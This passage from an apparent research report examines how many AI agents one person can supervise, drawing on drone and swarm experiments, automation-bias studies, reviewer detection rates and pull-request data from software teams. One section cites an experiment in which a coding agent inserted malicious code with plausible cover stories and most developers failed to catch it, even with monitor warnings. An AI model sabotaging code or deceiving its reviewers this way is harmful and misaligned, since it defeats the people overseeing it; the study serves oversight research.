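| Points inspected by the fleet (multiplied out) | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, as pilots rated it (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The fan-out one infers from this table depends on whether one cares more about output per drone or about the pilots' knowledge of which drones were in trouble. Going from five drones to ten barely reduced output per drone, but that knowledge fell by about a quarter. Going from ten to fifteen mainly reduced output per drone. That drop may have little to do with attention, because the fleet had inspected 482 of 532 points and had few left to inspect. Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6, which they treat as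 an upper bound, and they consider five to ten drones the practical range. One pilot was more cautious, saying that five would be comfortable, ten would be pushing it, and he would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

The largest numbers come from OFFSET, a program in which the US military's research agency, DARPA, tested swarms at urban combat training grounds. An earlier project had put fifty aircraft under a team of two. At OFFSET's final exercise, in November 2021, one user commanded the 174 vehicles, including 84 aircraft, of Taranta and colleagues at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. The user chose tactics with gestures, and software translated each tactic into simpler behaviours and then into movements for every vehicle. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that a second team designed its system for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, although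 its whole fleet at the final exercise had 183. With another system, described in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the user only marked the areas worth exploring and the robots divided the ground among themselves. Its designers left the effect on the user's mental load for a later experiment.

The teams that built the systems ran these trials as demonstrations. The trials show that one person can send 174 vehicles on a mission. Estimating a fan-out would also require knowing how much worse the vehicles perform under one commander than under several, and how often a vehicle fails without the commander noticing.

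Becker and colleagues put up to 500 robots with no autonomy under one person's control. In their online game, players pushed a block through an S-shaped maze using robots that all obeyed the same command. Players finished fastest with about 130 robots. The researchers had expected that more would always be better, but they had held the swarm's total force constant, and they think the relative sizes of the robots, the obstacles and the block may explain the result. Limits on the players' attention probably had little effect, since steering 500 robots takes the same keystrokes as steering one.

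Why do these numbers differ by a factor of a hundred?

| Machines per person | Where the number comes from | What one human decision covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.66 and 2.30 (*Plan or not*) | Calculated from the attention one robot needed | One robot's next action |
| About 8 (Olsen and Wood) | Plateau in a simulated search | One robot's destination |
| 5 to 10 (Xu and colleagues) | Simulated fleets of three sizes | One drone's problem or route |
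| About 130 (Becker and colleagues) | Fastest swarm size in a game | The direction of every robot |
| 174 (Taranta and colleagues) | Field demonstration | A manoeuvre by a group of vehicles |

The last column accounts for most of the difference, because one order to a swarm covers many vehicles. The numbers also depend on how success was defined and on the machines' autonomy, which determines how often each one needs a decision. Eight is the point beyond which extra robots add little, five to ten is the range in which pilots still felt in control, and 174 is a number that worked once. The drone fleet is the closest of these cases to an organization with a hundred agents on a hundred unrelated jobs, because no single command covers all the jobs.

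Experiments with software agents have so far produced numbers near the low end. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 16 developers complete sets of short coding tasks with several agents at once, both with their usual tools and with an added display. The display helped them plan around dependencies between tasks, logged each agent's work and showed which agent was waiting for an answer. With the display, developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate but supervised only about one more agent at their busiest. Of the 14 experienced developers the researchers interviewed beforehand, more used three agents at a time than any other number.

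The developers kept better track of their agents with the display, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. Long and colleagues conclude that making parallel work easier to monitor does not by itself make it easier to verify. In terms of the fan-out formula, the display probably reduced waiting time and the time people spent choosing an agent much more than the time they needed to judge the work.

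### Why supervisors miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The founding experiment is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Students with the aid caught only about three in five of the events it failed to announce, while students without it caught nearly all of them.

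Vigilance also declines with time, even when people try to stay alert. In a classic experiment reported in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and signal whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

People are also more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for a particular kind of object in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

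If the same is true of AI agents, reviewers would miss a larger share of errors as agents got better. With reviewers who behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, an agent that was wrong half the time would have undetected errors in 3.5% of its work, and an agent that was wrong 1% of the time would have them in 0.3%. The second agent is still much safer, but its errors are fifty times rarer and its undetected errors only about twelve times rarer, so an organization that assumed a constant detection rate would underestimate how many errors go undetected. Reviewing a contract is not much like searching a picture, so we can't infer from these figures how often reviewers would miss errors in office work.

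### How many errors reviewers of AI agents catch

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six small jobs and a coding agent to do them. By design, the agent wrote correct code for two of the jobs. For two others, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the fault. For the last two, the code failed silently: it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or went wrong on unusual inputs. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

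Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% on one job to 75% on another, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. People who often gave AI agents multi-step work did not do measurably better than people who rarely did. This suggests that the supervisors an organization trains need to know the work itself, which takes much longer to learn than how to use the agents.

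People who missed a defect were usually confident in the code. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they caught, and one said the reverse. A manager would therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure, and somewhat more by asking whether they checked this job as carefully as usual.

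People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on jobs where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on jobs where they missed it. Some of the difference is presumably time spent repairing the code, so five more minutes might not have helped them catch the defects they missed. They went without typing for 62% of the time on jobs where they caught the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it, which is consistent with more reading and thinking.

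Real supervisors might do better than this, since they know their own software and have more at stake. They might also do worse, because two thirds of the jobs in the experiment had something wrong with them, and a good agent makes errors much less often.

Results for other kinds of office work are similar. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent that uses a web browser. In the paper's first study, 12 employees of a technology firm had the agent run three errands at once: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect tuna recipes, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The person and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed errands wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed,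 but none of those three found the correct answer.

In the last study, 12 other employees each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, and took just under four minutes per answer. They were right 73% of the time when they had the agent's ordinary record of its steps. They accepted almost all of the correct answers but recognized only 13 of the 24 wrong ones, a figure calculated from the published averages. A reviewer working at that speed could check 15 answers an hour and would miss nearly half of the wrong ones.

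Deliberate sabotage seems to be even harder to spot. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted malicious code, and 94% failed to detect it, mainly because they had barely reviewed the code. Some accepted a plausible cover story, and others had come to trust the agent through routine use.

People also miss planted errors in human work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. Low detection rates for AI agents' errors may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of reviewing as to misplaced trust in machines. These low rates are still a problem, because an organization with many agents has far more work to review.

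Expert reviewers are harder to mislead when they have already formed their own view. In a pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI system's estimate. They switched sides to follow the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgment in 38. The harmful switches were about 7% of all assessments. Wrong advice must have misled the experts at a higher rate than that, because the 560 include many cases where the AI was right or agreed with the expert.

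Time pressure left that 7% unchanged but made the experts' errors larger. The experiment is one of the few that directly test how workload affects people who check AI output. The *FleetScape* pilots lost track of individual drones as their fleets grew, and the browser agent's users did badly with three errands at once, though Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not compare them with people who had only one. None of these experiments both varied the number of software agents per person and counted the errors that people missed. Such an experiment would be the most useful one for setting a limit. Supervisors plausibly miss more errors as they take on more agents, but without that experiment, how many more can only be guessed.

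### Remedies that researchers have tested

An organization could plant errors in the work it sends to reviewers, both to measure how many they catch and to keep them alert. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues provides indirect evidence on whether planted errors keep reviewers alert, because participants met obvious failures as well as silent ones. They caught 12 of the 24 silent failures that came directly after an obvious one, and 1 of 11 when one correct job came in between. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the jobs.

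If the effect of an obvious failure wears off after one good job, keeping people alert by planting errors would take about one planted error for every real job, and reviewers would spend half their time on fakes. Feedback may work better. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw which of their first three solutions had failed, and their detection rate for silent defects rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Some of this improvement could be due to practice, since there was no comparison group without feedback. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so they may have learned what to look for without learning how often they missed it.

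The remedy software makers most often provide is an explanation, usually a record of what the agent did and why. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways to summarize that record. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked each claim to evidence, and 65% with a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The list also took the longest, at around nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with about seven for the flowchart and five for the written summary. The ranking is tentative because each format came with different questions, but the reasons people gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process look reasonable without showing how well the agent carried out each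 step.

The researchers then built the list of requirements and assumptions into a full display, with links to the evidence, and tested it against the ordinary record. People who recognized a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the display, compared with 271 with the record. But the published averages imply that they recognized 13 of 24 wrong answers with either one. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident about it with the display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The display put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent had assessed as met, even when the assessment was wrong, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. An organization that judged the display by review speed would have considered it a success and might have assigned each reviewer more agents.

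*Trusting the Tool* summarizes earlier research that may explain this failure. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the task, and can increase it otherwise. In the browser study, many people checked an answer by redoing the task themselves, so the explanation had not made checking much easier.

Another approach is to slow reviewers down by making them decide before they see the AI's advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people then rely less on wrong advice. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* decided first, but still abandoned 38 correct judgments after seeing the AI's advice. The larger drawback is that a supervisor who works out her own answer first is doing the agent's job a second time, which reduces her fan-out to about one. This could be worthwhile for a diagnosis, but not for most of the work that people give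 to agents.

A compulsory wait is easier to implement but has less evidence to support it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that successful reviewers took longer, but this doesn't show that a delay makes reviewers successful. In interviews before the experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Someone who has to wait two minutes before pressing "approve" could do the same.

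An employer would also find it hard to tell whether a reviewer is paying attention. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* wore eye-tracking glasses and watches that recorded their heartbeat and breathing, but neither device reliably predicted whether someone was about to miss a defect. Keystrokes and mouse movements were also poor measures of effort, because the people who caught defects had often stopped typing to read.

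Selective alerts are meant to save attention by directing it to the work most likely to be wrong. In the sabotage experiment that Long and colleagues cite, 56% of developers accepted the malicious code even when a monitor explicitly warned them about it, and some said afterwards that they hadn't thought much about the warnings. That still looks like an improvement on the 94% who failed to detect the code, though accepting it and failing to detect it are slightly different measures. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore a system, so adding more alerts is not a simple solution.

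Selective review saves more attention when the system is better at identifying its own doubtful work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The same staff could therefore handle about a third more work from the second system. This result supports the theoretical point that an agent's ability to recognize its own failures can matter more than its success rate. However, 76% is a low target for most professional work.

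Software can also comment on the review instead of the work. In a randomized study of over 20,000 peer reviews for a 2025 machine-learning conference, 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback on their review revised it. Evaluators who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. A more informative review does not necessarily catch more errors, but responding to the feedback takes the reviewer little time.

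### What does not carry over from robots

The drone and robot experiments are the best existing measurements of fan-out. Some of what they measured probably applies to office agents too, such as the time a supervisor spends choosing between machines and the time machines spend waiting for help.

Checking an AI agent's office work takes a different kind of judgment from supervising a robot. A status board can show that a drone has lost its GPS signal, so a pilot can see the problem at a glance. An invented figure in a report looks like a correct one, so a supervisor has to read the report, and may have to consult other sources, to find it. The interaction times from robot experiments mostly reflect noticing a problem and issuing a command, so they leave out this reading and checking, which is likely to be the largest part of an office supervisor's work.

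Agents also write faster than people can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5. Reading everything from one agent that wrote without a break would take six to nine people, which puts the fan-out well below one. People get above one by reading only part of the output, so for office agents the number of agents per person depends largely on how much people decide to leave unread.

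Robot experiments are also short. Xu and colleagues' missions lasted seven minutes, and a pilot who made a bad choice could see the result before the mission ended. An agent that prepares a market analysis may work for hours, and its mistakes may be discovered months later or never. Its supervisors get little of the feedback that seems to have helped the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, so there is less reason to expect them to improve with practice.

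In many office tasks it isn't clear what counts as an error, whereas a drone has either inspected a wall or not. In the aquarium errand, ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed differed on whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. Some people changed their minds about what they wanted after they saw the agent's result. A supervisor of office agents therefore has to decide what a good answer would be as well as whether the agent has produced one. Software can't easily flag an error that depends on a preference the supervisor hasn't settled.

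Supervision also begins before an agent starts running. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four kinds of oversight work: setting limits for an agent in advance, planning the task with it, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. An experiment that measures only how long people take to respond to a running machine leaves out the time they spend planning. Planning could still be worth the time if it makes the result easier to check.

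*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output cannot reliably catch its errors, and that people should therefore supervise more closely while the agent is working. The low detection rates support the first claim. The second is less certain, because people recognized the fewest wrong answers with the flowchart, the display that showed the agent's process most prominently. Closer supervision would also shorten neglect time and so lower fan-out, to one if a person has to watch an agent continuously.

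The swarm results are the hardest to apply to AI agents. In another version of Becker and colleagues' game, players did better when the display showed only the centre and spread of the swarm than when it showed every robot, and early testers were overwhelmed when they had to track a hundred robots individually. A summary was enough because the robots were interchangeable and the player could see whether the block had moved. A manager with a hundred agents drafting a hundred contracts could also look at a summary, such as the average length or the share that passed an automatic check, but it would not reveal a wrong clause in one contract.

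Some office work can be made more like supervising drones. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily recognized faulty code when a check failed, but the 43 defects they failed to fix had all passed the checks. By writing more tests for its software, a company can turn some silent failures into visible ones, which a supervisor can handle much as a pilot handles a warning light. Tests are easier to write for code than for a legal opinion, and they catch only faults that someone has thought to test for.

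## Records from software teams that use coding agents

Software development is the best place to look for a limit on supervision in real work, because developers use agents more than people in any other profession and their reviews are recorded automatically. Early in 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A colleague normally reviews each pull request, or proposed change, before anyone merges it into the program, and the hosting service logs every submission, comment and approval.

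### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for coding tools with no limit on users or tokens, so developers were not held back by a shortage of computing power. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

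Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To separate the two, He and colleagues used the fact that developers started with the tools in different months. They compared each developer's output before and after the start, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. In its simplest form, the model is

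log(monthly pull requests) = developer's usual level + company-wide level that month + effect of using AI

If a deadline made everyone submit 10% more in one month, the middle term absorbs it.

The main estimate is that AI had raised developers' output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using it, and the rest built up with use. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, gave average effects of 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start, and the keenest may have changed their habits in the same month.

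Developers do not seem to have padded their pull request counts to reach the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so they were not splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's use of AI grew far more than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of the spending probably replaced spending on Cursor, an older tool the company was phasing out, and some may have gone into harder changes. Still, a forecast that assumed output would grow in proportion to the computing power used would have been about ten times too high.

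### Where the reviewing went

The number of pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting.

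These percentages make it hard to see how differently the kinds of review grew. The table converts them into counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025. The counts are approximate because the published shares are approximate.

| What a person did | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9-fold |
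| Did not review | 11 | 99 | 9-fold |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1-fold |

Reviews with comments grew only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after the surge, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Nearly all the additional work was therefore approved without comment or received no human review.

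A person could review far more than three changes a month, so the number probably reflects how much time developers were willing to take from their own work, at a company that measured them by merged pull requests. A reviewer who leaves no comments may have read the change closely and found nothing to object to, or may have nothing to add because an AI reviewer has already pointed out the problems.

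Delays are better evidence that attention was scarce. At the worst point in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from the first work on it to the end of the process. That figure then fell because fewer changes went through careful review, which never returned to its earlier speed. Among pull requests that received a comment from a human reviewer, the slowest tenth still took over 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval.

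AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to merging, after He and colleagues adjusted for the author, the month and the size of the change. The AI-written requests didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from fixing the code.

Human review did not limit the number of agents or the amount of code at this company, because the company let work bypass it. If the company had required comments on the same 39% of pull requests as before, and reviewers had kept to their old pace, 1.5 times as many reviewers could have handled only about 1.5 times as many pull requests, roughly half the number it actually reached. A firm whose contracts or regulators demand careful human review would face something like that lower figure, unless it hired more reviewers or gave them more time. Much as Catalini and colleagues'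 model predicts, the company released more work with less checking when checking became scarce.

Data from one company can't show how common this is. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable setting, with generous budgets and many new projects. AI raised developers' output by 44% in software projects created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A bank that runs on decades-old software might get fewer pull requests from its agents and so have less trouble reviewing them.

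### What merge and revert rates miss

The available measures show no sudden drop in quality as human review declined, although one would expect a drop if review had been catching serious errors. Developers merged 85% of pull requests by the end, compared with 91% before. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, once He and colleagues adjusted for how busy that author was.

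The merge rate is a weak measure of quality because it depends on how strict reviewers are. If they become more lenient, more bad changes get merged and the rate goes up. Reverts are more informative, but a team reverts a change only after someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. Neither measure would detect code that works but is hard to maintain.

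Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers may finally have had time to fix old bugs, or the new code may have had more bugs to fix. He and colleagues could not tell which because they did not have the company's records of reported bugs.

Even a perfect count of defects per pull request might have changed very little. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious defect, and a human review with comments catches half of the defects in the changes it covers. The share of all changes released with a serious defect is then 4.0% when such reviews cover 39% of changes, and 4.5% when they cover 21%. That rise would be easy to miss, but with 3.1 times as many changes, the number of defects that reach users would more than triple, from 4 to about 14 for every 100 original pull requests. A flat revert rate is compatible with this increase, and also with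 human comments that never caught many defects.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) looked for defects more directly. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in public Python projects, and checked how often each kind had introduced a bug. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about agents, but less so about unsupervised ones, because the comparison covers only work that someone chose to merge. People also mostly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the data end in November 2025.

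Reviewers also spend time on work they reject. In the same data, projects merged 90% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 38% of those from Devin, an agent made by Cognition. If someone examines every submission, each accepted change takes about 1.1 reviews for Codex and 2.6 for Devin. The two agents worked on different projects, so this is not a fair test of their abilities. Still, a reviewer could get more than twice as many accepted changes from one stream of work as from another in the same number of hours.

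### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the gains beyond merged pull requests, toward finished products, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. It distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task alone. It matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because developers who seem not to be using AI in the week of adoption may be using it privately.

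| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

A 17-fold increase in code thus became a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to people, who still have to review changes, combine them and decide what to launch. In their model, each stage combines what comes from the stage before with new human effort, and the key quantity is how easily one can substitute for the other. They put this elasticity of substitution at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), the output of a stage is

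output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

with all quantities equal to 1 at the start. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An infinite amount of code raises it by only 26% if human effort stays the same. Amdahl's law has the same form with an elasticity of 0.5, and with equal weights it would allow output to double. On this estimate, then, human work constrains software production more tightly than the simple version of the law implies.

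The estimate comes from the same drop it is meant to explain, so it is not independent evidence that people are the cause. Release counts can also miss increases in output, because a team that issues a new version every month may keep that schedule while putting three times as many improvements in each one.

Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at whether people used the resulting software. In four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, they found a moderate overall increase in new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or users have not found them yet, and the data don't show which. If users have not found them, the limit is customers' attention, which more reviewing would not increase. The study leaves out software that organizations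 write only for their own use and much of the software made for businesses, which is what He and colleagues' company sells.

### How people review agents' work on GitHub

Public projects seem to have moved in the opposite direction from He and colleagues' company, toward more human review of agents' work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in public projects had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests.

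That trend is less certain than it appears. The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while nobody but the author examined 21.5% of human-written ones. That developer can count as a reviewer, since an agent wrote the code, or as an author approving her own work. Agarwal and colleagues report that agents' work receives more independent review than human work under the first definition and less under the second. They also cite a study by Yu and coauthors that followed individual reviewers and found the reverse trend, with reviewers giving more approvals and fewer comments over time. Both trends could be real if more people now look at agents' work but each looks less closely.

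For oversight bandwidth, the definition of review matters less than whether anyone spends time on the code. But a developer who wrote the agent's instructions may share its misunderstanding of the task, so she is less likely to notice it when she reviews the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Duma and coauthors in which people involved with AI-written pull requests were often steering the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. By contrast, He and colleagues found no additional rounds, perhaps because coworkers in a company can settle things in person.

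Volunteers who maintain public software can refuse work, which a company's reviewers mostly cannot. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, who said they did not reject AI-written changes on principle. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence that it worked, and an identifiable person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to supply the explanation and testing, so requiring them moves part of the verification work back to the person who used the agent. The total work may not fall by much, but as more people use agents, they do that part themselves instead of leaving it to a few maintainers.

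Some projects have made such requirements formal. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of 118 AI policies among the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. They also describe a study of 294 projects in which the share of work accepted from one-time contributors was about 18% lower than expected. Maintainers may be protecting reviewers' attention by turning away strangers, including some who did careful work without AI.

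### How closely people supervise Claude Code

Pull requests show what happens to an agent's work after it is finished. The most evidence on how people supervise agents while they are running comes from Anthropic's analysis of how people use its own product.

In the autonomy data introduced earlier, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped or someone interrupted it, The Decoder reports. If the user then needed 15 seconds to read and reply (an illustrative figure), the fan-out formula would give four sessions at a time, which is within the three to five that OpenAI's engineers could comfortably manage. However, the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A user whose runs all lasted 45 minutes and took 5 minutes each to check could supervise ten agents. Newer models have come out since then, so typical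 runs may be longer now.

Anthropic argues that the longest runs grew too smoothly for better models to be the only cause, since improvement from new models alone would come in jumps. It thinks that users also came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks. But Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the setting, and Anthropic acknowledges that the rise in automatic approval among experienced users may partly reflect their taste rather than trust. The evaluator METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Comparing run lengths with this estimate doesn't measure agents' unused capacity, because the five hours describes how hard a task is, and the agent might finish it in minutes.

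On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than its users interrupted it. Each question takes up the supervisor's time. In 35% of these pauses, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in another 13% it asked about a vague request, so nearly half of the questions were about what the user wanted. A more capable agent might guess better and ask less often, but only the user knows the answer. Another 12% of pauses were for missing passwords or access rights, and 11% were for approval. An organization could prevent most of both kinds by giving agents more authority in advance.

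Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and examines who directs the agent well. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that output at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes, far longer than the typical run, so many users must be skipping most of it.

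People who knew more about the task got more from each instruction. Novices' sessions produced about five actions and 600 words per instruction, while experts' sessions produced 12 actions and 3,200 words. Novices' sessions succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate knowledge or above. When something went wrong, novices gave up in 19% of sessions and everyone else in 5% to 7%. Most of the advantage came from reaching intermediate level, and an organization can bring people to that level much faster than it can train experts.

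Knowing the task mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. If this holds up, accountants could direct agents that write accounting software, and there would be far more potential supervisors than programmers.

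In the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, however, advanced programmers caught far more of the silent defects than beginners did. The two results are compatible because Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the tests passed or the user was satisfied, and a silent failure usually meets both conditions. Anthropic did not observe whether the code worked later. So the accountant may be as good as a programmer at getting an agent to produce something that seems right, but much worse at noticing when it is wrong. Claude also judged each user's expertise from the same transcript as the outcome, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went well could therefore have made its user look more expert.

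### One engineer, 64 agents and a million tests

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. He thought the job would otherwise take three engineers about a year.

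He did it in 11 days with about 50 workflows, each a loop in which some agents wrote code, others looked for faults and others made corrections. During the translation, 64 agents worked in parallel. This is a better measure of fan-out than the number of workflows, which covered successive stages and did not all run at once. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Sumner did much of his own work before the agents began translating. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide for the other agents. Another workflow listed how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Sumner read over both documents, then had agents translate three of the 1,448 files as a trial. When he started them on the rest, they began undoing one another's work within about two minutes. He had Claude change their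 instructions so that they could no longer use the commands that caused this.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the workflows and checked their output for faults. When he found one, he changed the process that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand, so the fix applied to all the files still to come. The agents could also work without him. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a stage when they worked from midnight until 11:30 in the morning, partly while Sumner and his team slept, on about 16,000 errors reported by the Rust compiler, the program that turns code into runnable software.

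Sumner could not have reviewed the result in the ordinary way, because the final pull request added more than a million lines. At an illustrative 500 lines an hour, reading them would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. He relied instead on Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million separate checks of the program's behaviour. The tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of the program, so the team could run the same tests on both.

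The tests replaced human reading of the code on a large scale, but the port still depended on human judgment about what Bun should do. Bun's developers had made those judgments over the previous five years as they built the program and its tests, and the port reused them. Almost any question about what the new program should do could also be answered by checking the old one. Checking the agents' work took a nearly fixed amount of human time however much code they wrote, which is the case in the earlier theory where fan-out keeps rising.

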